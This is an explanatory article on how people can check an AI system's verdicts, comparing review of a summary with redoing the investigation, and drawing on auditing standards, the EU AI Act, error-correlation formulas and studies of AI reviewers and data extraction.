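# Reviewing an AI's Verdict or Redoing the Investigation Behind It

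## What is the difference between reviewing a verdict and redoing the investigation?

A verdict is the conclusion that an AI system or a person reports after examining evidence. Someone overseeing an AI system can check its verdict by reviewing it or by redoing the investigation. Reviewing a verdict means judging it from the account of whoever reached it. Redoing the investigation means examining the primary evidence again and reaching one's own conclusion. Primary evidence is the images, records, code or texts that the verdict is about, as opposed to anyone's description of them. Reviewing usually takes much less work, but it misses some kinds of mistake altogether.

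Suppose a company gives a year's expense claims to an AI agent, a language model that can open files and work through a long task without a person directing each step. The folder holds 2,000 claims with their receipts, the emails in which managers approved trips, and the office door-badge log. The agent reads all of it and reports that a salesman falsified 14 claims. His manager must decide whether to act, which may mean dismissing him. At three minutes a claim, she would need 100 hours to read all 2,000 claims and 42 minutes to read the 14. Reading the agent's one-page summary would take perhaps two minutes.

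### Levels of access and kinds of error

What the manager can find out depends first on what she has in front of her. There are six levels of access:

1. The verdict alone: the salesman falsified 14 claims.
2. The verdict with an argument. The agent adds that 14 hotel and taxi receipts carry dates on which the badge log places him in the office.
3. The verdict with an argument and links to selected evidence. She can open the 14 receipts and the matching lines of the badge log.
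4. The whole record with the verdict visible. She has the complete folder and the agent's report beside it.
5. The whole record with the verdict hidden until she has decided. This is a blinded second read: she goes through the folder without knowing whom the agent accused, or of what.
6. Fresh collection of evidence. She goes outside the folder, asks the hotels for their own booking records and hears the salesman's side.

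A manager who has just the verdict, or the verdict and an argument for it, can only review it. If she also has links to the primary evidence, she can do a spot check, which means comparing one selected part of the verdict with that evidence. She needs at least the whole record to redo the investigation, but she may not redo it even if she has the record. With the folder and the report side by side, she may read everything and make up her own mind, or she may look up the 14 claims, find them as described and stop there.

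The agent can wrongly accuse the salesman for three reasons. It may misread a record, such as a receipt dated 03/11 that means 3 November but that the agent takes for 11 March, when he was at his desk. It may read a record correctly but leave it out of the report, such as an email in which his former manager approved a hotel near the office during a trade fair. Or the record that would clear him may never have reached the folder, because the hotel printed wrong dates on its receipts and corrected only its own books. Each failure can also protect a guilty person. For example, the agent might take a forged receipt for a genuine one, or fail to report a colleague who claimed the same dinner twice.

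| What the reviewer has | Can expose a misread record? | Can expose a record left out of the report? | Can expose a record never collected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Only if the verdict is implausible on its face | No, unless the reviewer already knows of it | No, unless the reviewer already knows of it |
| Verdict and argument | Only if the argument contradicts itself or something the reviewer knows | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception |
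| Verdict, argument and selected links | Yes, in the linked records | Only if a linked record points to it | Only if a linked record points to it |
| Whole record, verdict visible | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer looks beyond the cited records | Only if something in the record points to it |
| Whole record, verdict hidden | Yes | Yes | Only if something in the record points to it |
| Fresh collection | Yes, if the reviewer also rereads the old records | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the new search reaches it |

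These entries describe what a careful reviewer could find, and a hurried one will find less. User studies have tested whether people open the links they get.

A manager who has only the report cannot detect records that the agent left out without saying so, however carefully she reads. Suppose that two folders are identical except that one contains the email approving the hotel. An agent that ignores the email writes the same report from both folders, word for word, so she cannot tell which folder the report came from. The links do not help much, because the agent chose them, and all 14 may lead to real receipts that it read correctly. She can get further only with information from outside the report. She may remember the trade fair, or, if the report states how many claims the agent read, she can compare that number with the accounts department's own count. If the agent discloses that it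 set some records aside, she knows where to look.

The same reasoning applies to the hotels' own books. If two hotels keep different books but issue identical receipts, the company's folders will be identical, and a reviewer who reads only the folder can't tell the two situations apart, whether or not the review is blinded.

Financial auditors have long faced this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes two claims implicit in any set of accounts in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. "Occurrence" means that the recorded transactions took place, while "completeness" means that every transaction that belongs in the accounts is there. A test that works for one claim can be useless for the other. In an example from the accountancy body ACCA, an auditor who compares a company's listed debts to suppliers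 with invoices tests whether those debts are valid, but learns nothing about unrecorded debts. To find those, ACCA suggests looking at payments and invoices from after the end of the accounting period. Similarly, the manager who opens the 14 linked receipts can check those receipts but won't learn whether any are missing.

Under the PCAOB rules, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion on a relevant claim in the accounts, and evidence the auditor obtains directly counts as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Auditors can inspect records, get written confirmation from outside parties, or use "reperformance", which means independently repeating a procedure the company's staff carried out. They may not project results from items picked for a particular characteristic onto the whole population. So if all 14 receipts turn out as the agent described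 them, the manager still knows nothing about the other 1,986 claims. The PCAOB wrote these rules for company accounts, and they do not measure how many errors each procedure catches. But the reasoning about omissions applies whoever wrote the report, and questioning an AI agent about its own verdict seems much like questioning a company's staff.

### Missed cases, false alarms and automation bias

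Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that an examiner finds, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the examiner leaves alone. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 claims are false, and the 14 that the agent flagged include 12 of them. Its sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 60%. It wrongly flagged two of the 1,980 honest claims, so its specificity is 1,978 out of 1,980, or 99.9%. Even with specificity that high, one in seven of its accusations is wrong, because honest claims outnumber false ones by 99 to 1.

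Checking only what a system flags can correct false alarms but cannot recover missed cases. If the manager opens the 14 flagged receipts and judges each one correctly, she removes both false alarms, and specificity rises to 100%. Sensitivity stays at 60% because the eight false claims that the agent missed are among the 1,986 receipts she did not open. If some of those eight belong to other employees, she is about to treat a problem that is common in the department as one man's dishonesty.

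How much each mistake matters depends on the setting. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which inconveniences a customer, with a clinic that fails to detect a breast cancer, which can be fatal. In the expense case, a false alarm may end a career, so the manager has more reason than the bank to care about specificity.

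The manager's own check also has a sensitivity, the share of wrong verdicts she rejects, and a specificity, the share of correct verdicts she accepts. If she approves every report, her specificity is 100% and her sensitivity is zero.

People drift toward that position through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. The EDPS considers a decision to be automated, in effect, if the person formally responsible for it accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. It cites VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because officers who checked every case thoroughly would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. The EDPS concedes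 that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool. Distinguishing sound trust from automation bias would require knowing how often the officers followed the system when it was wrong.

Seeing the whole record with the verdict visible and seeing it with the verdict hidden are treated as different levels because of automation bias. Although the reviewer can check nearly the same things at both levels, a manager who already knows that the salesman stands accused may read an ambiguous taxi receipt as one more sign of guilt, and may never look closely at anyone else. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a critical decision. In the sequential version, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, both people decide at the same time without knowing each other's answer, which keeps the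 first judgment from influencing the second. The EDPS suggests a similar arrangement for a person working with a machine, where time allows, in which operators record their own judgment before they see the system's.

If the verdict is hidden, the manager cannot go straight to the 14 claims, so her work takes 100 hours instead of 42 minutes. If she and the agent then disagree, someone else has to settle the matter, which is called arbitration. Hiding the verdict also does not protect against error correlation, the degree to which two examiners make mistakes on the same cases.

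Access also does little good if employers do not want their staff to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), a computer system compared tax-office income data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but many processed notices without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. A more detailed report from the system would not have removed those targets.

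### Investigations that outrun their readers

With AI agents, an overseer can no longer assume that an investigation took about as long to carry out as it would take to repeat. An agent can go through the 2,000 claims while the manager is at lunch, and start on the next department's before she has finished the summary. Her reading speed doesn't change, so as the agent gets faster, the gap widens between the time it takes to produce a verdict and the time it would take her to redo the work, and she is more tempted to settle for the summary.

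*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI systems that generate research ideas, run experiments and write up the results, and examined what 24 runnable systems make available to an outside checker. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution traces (step-by-step records of what the program did) that a checker would need to reproduce a run. For the rest, a reader can at most inspect the code, and cannot retrace how the system reached a particular result. Ding and colleagues call this shortage of checkable evidence the "verification gap". The sample is small and mostly limited to computational research, so we can infer little from the percentages about agents that audit expenses. But the survey does show that a developer can publish a system's code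 and still leave out what a second investigator needs.

Reviewers often handle large volumes of decisions by examining a sample. The EDPS accepts this as practical, with two reservations. Reviewers usually look at the sampled decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened. Errors in cases outside the sample may also go unnoticed, particularly if the system does worse for some groups than for others. The EDPS therefore recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

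### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act will require at least two people to check one kind of AI verdict. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. When a system does remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database, users may not act on a match until at least two people with suitable skills, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

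The two-person requirement has a narrow scope. The Act's list of high-risk systems, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission also excludes a face-recognition gate that checks stadium visitors against a list of banned people, because the visitors step in front of the camera themselves. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, the requirement does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

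The rule will not apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, the date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

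The rule may secure less independence than its wording suggests. In *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers justified the requirement by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. They added that it should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, that one of the two people may be the system's own operator, and that automatically logging the two separate verifications may be enough. The two people must therefore check the match separately from each other, but either may see the system's answer first, and someone who has to confirm a match will ordinarily know what the match is. An organisation could blind the checks by showing each person the camera image with several similar faces and not marking the one the system chose, but neither the article nor the recital requires this.

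## When does a second opinion add information?

The EU's two-person rule assumes that a second examiner will catch some of the first one's mistakes. The number caught depends on the second examiner's skill and on whether the two tend to go wrong on the same cases. A second examiner who makes exactly the same mistakes as the first adds no information, even if both make very few.

### The chance that both examiners miss an error

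Suppose two examiners search the same material for errors, and an error counts as caught if either of them notices it. It then escapes only if both miss it, which happens with probability

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second examiners miss a given error, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, a miss by one examiner doesn't change the probability that the other misses the same error. If ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The term p₁·p₂ is the probability that both miss the error when their misses are independent. The rest of the formula is the covariance of the two misses, which equals ρ times the product of their standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

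If two examiners each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, 12% get past both (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Out of 100 errors, the first examiner misses 20, of which an independent second examiner would catch 16 and a correlated one would catch eight. Testing each examiner separately would not reveal this difference, because each one misses 20% alone.

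In practice ρ is usually above zero, if only because some errors are hard for anyone to catch, such as a false date on a smudged receipt. It can fall below zero if the second examiner is strongest where the first is weakest. In this example, a ρ of −0.25 would mean no error escaped both examiners.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which become more common when either examiner can raise one. If two independent examiners each wrongly flag 1% of the 1,980 honest expense claims, together they will flag about 39, compared with about 20 for one examiner.

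### Reviewers who usually endorse the first verdict

So far both examiners have looked at every case. Now suppose that the reviewer examines the evidence only in a fraction e of cases, and endorses the first verdict in the rest. Where the reviewer looks, errors escape at the joint rate J given by the formula above. Where the reviewer doesn't look, everything the first examiner missed escapes. The overall share of errors that escape is

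e·J + (1−e)·p₁

With two examiners who each miss 20% of errors when they do look, this gives:

| Share of cases the reviewer examines | Errors that escape if ρ = 0 | Errors that escape if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 12% |
| 50% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 16% | 18% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

The benefit of a second opinion is proportional to the share of cases the reviewer examines. An independent reviewer who examines half the cases catches no more errors than a reviewer with a ρ of 0.5 who examines all of them. An organisation that counts every endorsement as a full second examination will therefore underestimate its error rate. If its reviewers examine one case in ten, it may believe that 4% of errors escape when the true figure is 18.4%.

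In this model, the reviewer chooses cases independently of where the errors are. A reviewer who is good at spotting suspicious cases will do better than the table shows, and one who opens only flagged cases will do worse.

### Separate judgment and separate evidence

Two examiners can be independent by judging the same evidence separately or by drawing on separate evidence. In the expense case, a colleague who reads the same folder separately may catch a date that the agent misread, but can catch a date that the hotel misprinted only by checking the hotel's own books.

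*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much separate evidence can add. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill, and the doctor flags 70 of them along with 999 healthy people. A person the doctor flags therefore has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, they will both flag 49 of the ill and about 10 of the healthy, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

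Suppose instead that both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, and the doctor and the AI always react to it the same way. Then the second flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who puts the chance at 83% in that situation is showing correlation neglect, or treating two opinions as independent when they share evidence. The manager would make this mistake if she opened the 14 linked receipts, found them damning, and then took the agent's verdict as further confirmation, even though the agent reached it from the same receipts.

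In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how professionals combine an AI's reading with their own. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays drawn from the records of 324 patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared their diagnoses with the average opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, so the experiment can't show how accurate today's systems are, but it is still informative about how people use a second reading.

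Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026 version) report that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdicts. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history did help, reducing the average deviation from the specialists' verdicts by 4%.

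This fits the distinction between judgment and evidence, since the AI had looked at the same X-ray as the radiologists, while the clinical history gave them new information. The comparison slightly favours the history, because the five specialists had also seen it when they set the reference standard.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested which mistakes could produce this pattern. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. Too little weight would not by itself explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off. But when the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average moved in the wrong direction, raising their estimates when a correct calculation would have lowered them. A likely reason is that a 30% prediction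 looks alarming next to a low base rate, even if it is lower than one would expect the AI to give for an X-ray that the radiologist already finds suspicious.

Other evidence casts some doubt on this explanation. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation, and collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs. When people already put the chance of "over 21" above about 62%, an agreeing recommendation had no detectable average effect, whereas double-counting should have made them more confident. The model that Agarwal and colleagues favoured predicted these beliefs less accurately than two rules under which people move part of the way toward a belief that fits the recommendation. The participants were not experts and got a recommendation with no probability attached,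 so radiologists may well behave differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone who sees an AI's verdict counts the evidence twice.

### When a person, an AI or both should decide

Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI estimating an unknown quantity, such as how ill a patient is, from a pool of clues. Each sees some of the clues and averages them. Estimates based on more clues have higher precision, which is the inverse of their variance around the truth. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's clues that the person has already seen.

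A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would on average never do worse for seeing the AI's estimate. A person who ignores it has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where τ_A is the AI's precision and T is the sum of three precisions: the AI's, the person's and that of what was known beforehand. The second term is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an error of 1 divided by the sum of the person's precision and the prior precision, and the AI alone has the matching figure. Whoever has the smallest error should decide.

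The table shows the result when the person's precision and the prior precision are both 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person who sees the AI's estimate is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision up to 1.55 | AI precision above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI precision below 0.68 | AI precision from 0.68 to 1.10 | AI precision above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI precision below 1 | Never | AI precision above 1 |

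If the overlap between the person's information and the AI's is under one half, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm because its estimate mostly repeats what the person already knows, and the person counts that information twice. Above a second threshold, 75% with these numbers, showing the person the AI's estimate is never the best choice.

In every row, if the AI is precise enough, leaving the person out reduces the error, but only because the person in the model never learns to discount evidence shared with the AI. If people discounted it properly, leaving them out would never reduce the error, though it might still be justified by the time it saves them. The model also treats the AI's precision and the overlap in evidence as known. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap to future research, and an overseer who has just received a verdict usually knows neither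 number.

The radiologist data support the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should handle each X-ray for one condition, airspace opacity, given the AI's prediction. Even when they penalized missed diagnoses very heavily, they assigned a radiologist to only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist did better without seeing the AI's prediction.

### A weaker examiner with the power to overrule

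Redoing an investigation can make the final decision worse if the second examiner is less accurate and has the last word. Suppose the first examiner gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and the second gets 80. If the second examiner's answer always stands, the final score is 80, however correlated the two examiners' answers are.

Suppose one examiner is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a second is right in 80. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 26 cases, with the first right in 18 and the second in eight. If the second examiner overrules the first in a random half of those disagreements, the number of correct verdicts falls from 90 to 85. To raise it above 90, the second examiner must be more than 2.25 times (18/8) as likely to overrule the first when right as when wrong. A less accurate examiner can therefore still help, but must be able to tell when to defer.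 Arbitration can also overrule a correct verdict, for instance by dismissing a cancer that one reader of a mammogram had spotted.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which one AI model answered, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answer, and the first model could then revise it. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. That reviewer produced one useful repair for every 2.3 rejections, compared with one for every 6.6 in self-review.

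Self-review did little damage mainly because the first model kept most of the correct answers that the review rejected. It changed three of the 18, and all three became wrong. If it had changed all 18, it would have been less accurate than with no review. Eighteen cases are a small sample, but they illustrate why the share of errors a reviewer detects is a poor basis for deciding whether to give it a veto.

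### Whether a second AI counts as independent

An AI serving as the second examiner can redo an investigation far faster than a person can, but it may share the first AI's blind spots because models often learn from similar data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern has continued, a second AI opinion may become less independent as models improve, although the models would also make fewer errors.

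Larger panels do not solve the problem of correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.39. In the example of two examiners who each miss 20% of errors, both would miss about 10% at that correlation, against 4% if they were independent. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are equivalent to is k/(1+(k−1)ρ). For nine judges it gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

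All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so the models' errors may be correlated to a different degree on plain questions of fact.

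Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short computer programs and asked AI models to review them. Each of three experiments used five programs with one bug apiece, and each model reviewed each program five times. In the first, Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. In the second, the programs broke rules of particular trades, such as how insurers divide up a premium. Claude found three of these bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between two known points. In all five runs it raised a different concern and declared the program correct.

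The third experiment used four models from three families. Adding a model from a different family sometimes helped. Gemini always spotted that a program had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, while the other three models never did. But all four missed a violated rule about medical diagnosis codes in all 20 reviews. Running the same model again hardly helped, because in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and program, the model either found the bug in all five runs or missed it in all five.

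Automated tests that spelled out the rules caught every bug, which shows that separate evidence, such as a written rule, can expose a mistake that no model recognises from the code alone. Zietsman wrote those tests knowing where the bugs were, so they do not show how well tests written for real software would perform. Each experiment used five bugs, and two of the four reviewers in the third experiment were built on Anthropic models, so the results can suggest how blind spots arise but not how common they are.

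When a different model finds something new, the change of model may not be the reason. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a comparison in which models from two families reviewed the same code change and each found problems that the other had missed. But the models had different permissions and computing budgets, and nobody had measured how many new problems a second run of the same model would find.

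A model seems to review its own work slightly better in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs, and scored reviews on a scale that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. A review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the review in a new session.

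Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, used fresh reviewers on a much larger scale. They set groups of AI agents to do theoretical research in five areas and required a new agent, with no memory of the work, to review every result. They also had one developer's model check work produced with another's. The agents found some serious errors this way. In optimisation, the agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. An agent auditing the work later discovered that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the results survived a recheck. Since every result was supposed to pass a fresh review, at least one reviewer had probably missed the flaw before the audit.

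Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in this work before any person had looked at it. But the agents produced 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes, and the two researchers reviewed only part of this output. They found no major error in that part, but they can't say how many errors no agent caught. They recommend that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change.

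## Does checking extracted data catch as much as extracting it again?

A systematic review gathers the published trials of a treatment and often pools their results into one estimate (meta-analysis). Someone first copies the number of patients, the doses, the results and many other details from each trial report into a table. People make many mistakes in this work, called data extraction, so review teams usually involve a second person. In single extraction with verification, the second person checks the first person's table against the reports and corrects it. In double extraction, the second person fills in a separate table without seeing the first, and the two then compare tables and resolve the differences.

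Comparing these two methods directly compares reviewing with redoing. The second person has the complete reports either way, and the methods differ in whether that person sees the first set of answers before reaching their own. Checkers also work from a form, where an empty cell is easy to notice. Gaps are harder to notice in the agent's summary that the manager reads in the expense example. If checking catches less than extracting again even with a form, it will probably do worse with a written report.

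### The melatonin study

Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues described their plan to compare the methods in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* and published the results in 2006. Two pairs of reviewers each extracted data from 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders, one pair by each method. In 2016, Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* that the 2006 study was still the only one on the trade-off.

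Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) summarised the results in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*. The total error rates differed by 21.7% in favour of double extraction, which took 49 minutes longer on average. Most of the difference came from wrong entries, while the difference in omitted items was 6.6% and not statistically significant. In six meta-analyses, neither method's data gave a pooled result significantly different from the reference. Double extraction therefore made the data more accurate without detectably changing the estimated effect of melatonin, though six meta-analyses on one topic could easily miss such a change.

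The 21.7% is probably a relative difference, meaning that checking would leave about 122 errors for every 100 left by double extraction. The figure appears in the text of the 2017 paper as a risk difference, which would mean 21.7 percentage points, but in a note to the paper's table as a "relative difference". Saldanha and colleagues also read it as about 20% more errors.

The same paper seems to contain another error. Mathes and colleagues describe a study that re-extracted two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses, and say that 63% of the meta-analyses had an error in at least one of the two. Their table lists ten such meta-analyses, or 37%, which is also the figure Saldanha and colleagues give. The 63% seems to be the share without an error. One member of the team had extracted these data and another had verified them, so the mistake apparently survived verification, though a single case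 can't show how often this happens.

A more serious weakness of the 2006 study is that Buscemi and colleagues counted errors against a table produced by one of the two methods they were comparing. One reviewer extracted the data, and an experienced statistician, better qualified than the study's checkers, verified it. If the statistician missed a mistake, a pair that got the item right by double extraction would have been marked wrong, while a checking pair that missed the same mistake would have been marked right. That probably favoured checking, so the true advantage of double extraction may be larger than reported. The two methods' tables also agreed on only 28% of items, which suggests that many entries left room for interpretation.

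### The Data Abstraction Assistant trial

The Data Abstraction Assistant is software that displays a trial report beside the extraction form and lets the extractor link each answer to the passage that supports it. *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025) describes the randomized trial of this software. The trial involved 26 pairs, each with one person who had written at least three published systematic reviews and one who had written fewer. Each pair extracted data from six articles, two by each of three methods, in random order. When a pair used checking, the less experienced member filled in the form and the more experienced one verified it. Two experienced reviewers prepared the answer key.

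The published results appeared in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019):

| Method | Items wrong or missing in the final table | Time per article |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, with the software | 17% | 46 minutes less than double extraction |
| Checking, without the software | 16% | About 66 minutes less than double extraction |
| Double extraction | 15% | – |

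In the trial, as in Buscemi and colleagues' melatonin study, double extraction left fewer errors than ordinary checking and took much longer, but the benefit was far smaller. Checking left about 7% more errors than double extraction in the trial, compared with 22% more in the melatonin study. An earlier conference report by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, found an error rate of 17% for both methods, with no significant difference. Checking took about 90 minutes on average and double extraction 142. The forms had a median of 121 items, so one percentage point is little more than one item per article, and on the 2019 figures a pair spent about an extra hour on double extraction to get one more entry right.

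This trial deserves more weight than the melatonin study, which had four extractors and one topic. Its result may depend partly on giving the checking to the stronger member of each pair, whereas the four reviewers in the melatonin study switched roles between articles. But experience made little difference overall. When E, Saldanha and colleagues analysed the double-extraction part of the trial in *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, more experienced people working alone got 19% of items wrong, against 21% for their less experienced partners. The gap was wider for items about the trials' results, where experience roughly halved the odds of an error.

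These figures also help explain why double extraction did no better. If the partners' mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 4% of items by the formula for joint errors, but the final tables had errors in 15%. The error correlation would be about 0.69 if all of these were shared mistakes, though some may be items on which the partners disagreed and then settled on the wrong answer. For the trials' results, omissions (45%) far outnumbered wrong entries (5%). When both partners overlook the same result in a long article, their tables agree, so they have no reason to recheck the article.

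Linking each answer to its source did not help the checkers find more errors. It added 20 minutes to ordinary checking, and the odds of an error were 12% higher than with double extraction. The links do let later readers see where each answer came from.

Checking can leave many errors in extracted data. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, gave extraction tasks to 100 postgraduate students and added a round of double-checking. According to the preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), the error rate measured by trial was 65% for drug trials and 60% for other treatments. Double-checking reduced these rates by about a third, to 45% and 40%. The experiment compared error rates before and after the double-check, so it can't show whether a separate extraction would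 have removed more.

Whether the remaining errors matter depends on which data they affect. In one study covered by Mathes and colleagues, a statistician checked 42 systematic reviews and found errors in about half. All of the errors changed the pooled figures, but none changed a review's conclusions. In another study, differences between extractors changed the estimated effect by at least one standard deviation in one of ten meta-analyses, which could make a useless treatment look impressive. Mathes and colleagues therefore suggest keeping double extraction for the data that determine a review's conclusions, such as its main outcomes. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* similarly concludes that double extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

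### When an AI fills in the table first

All the evidence so far comes from pairs of people. An AI can take over the first extraction, the slower part of the work, but a person saves time only if the AI's table needs few corrections. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* reports times for 75 trials, including times for work with an older machine-learning tool. Extracting a trial by hand took a median of 16.4 minutes, and verifying another person's extraction took 8.0. Correcting the tool's output took 13.8 minutes, nearly as long as extracting by hand.

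Language models have since made the saving much larger. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran the two approaches side by side within six systematic reviews that were already under way. In one, a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did all the work in the traditional way. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies:

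| Measure | AI extraction with human verification | Human-only extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted data that was correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted approach also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the reference standard as an enhanced human extraction, so that standard may, if anything, have favoured the human-only tables. The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that classifying errors required judgment and that they had trouble tracking time consistently. The Claude versions dated from 2023 and 2024, so current models may leave fewer errors for the person checking the data to correct.

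Missing items were the most common error in both approaches. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same pattern in language models working without a human check. The models' extractions were mostly correct but left out key information. Prompts tailored to the task raised the share they found by up to 15%. A checker has to read the article to find what the AI left out, which takes up some of the time the AI saved.

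Wrong entries are sometimes more common than missing ones. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial AI tool to repeat a human-made review of the costs of pancreatic cancer. Before any correction, an average of 73% of the AI's items were correct, 13% were wrong, 8% were missing and 5% were incomplete. A quarter of the cost figures were wrong. The human table served as the standard, so any mistakes in it counted against the AI.

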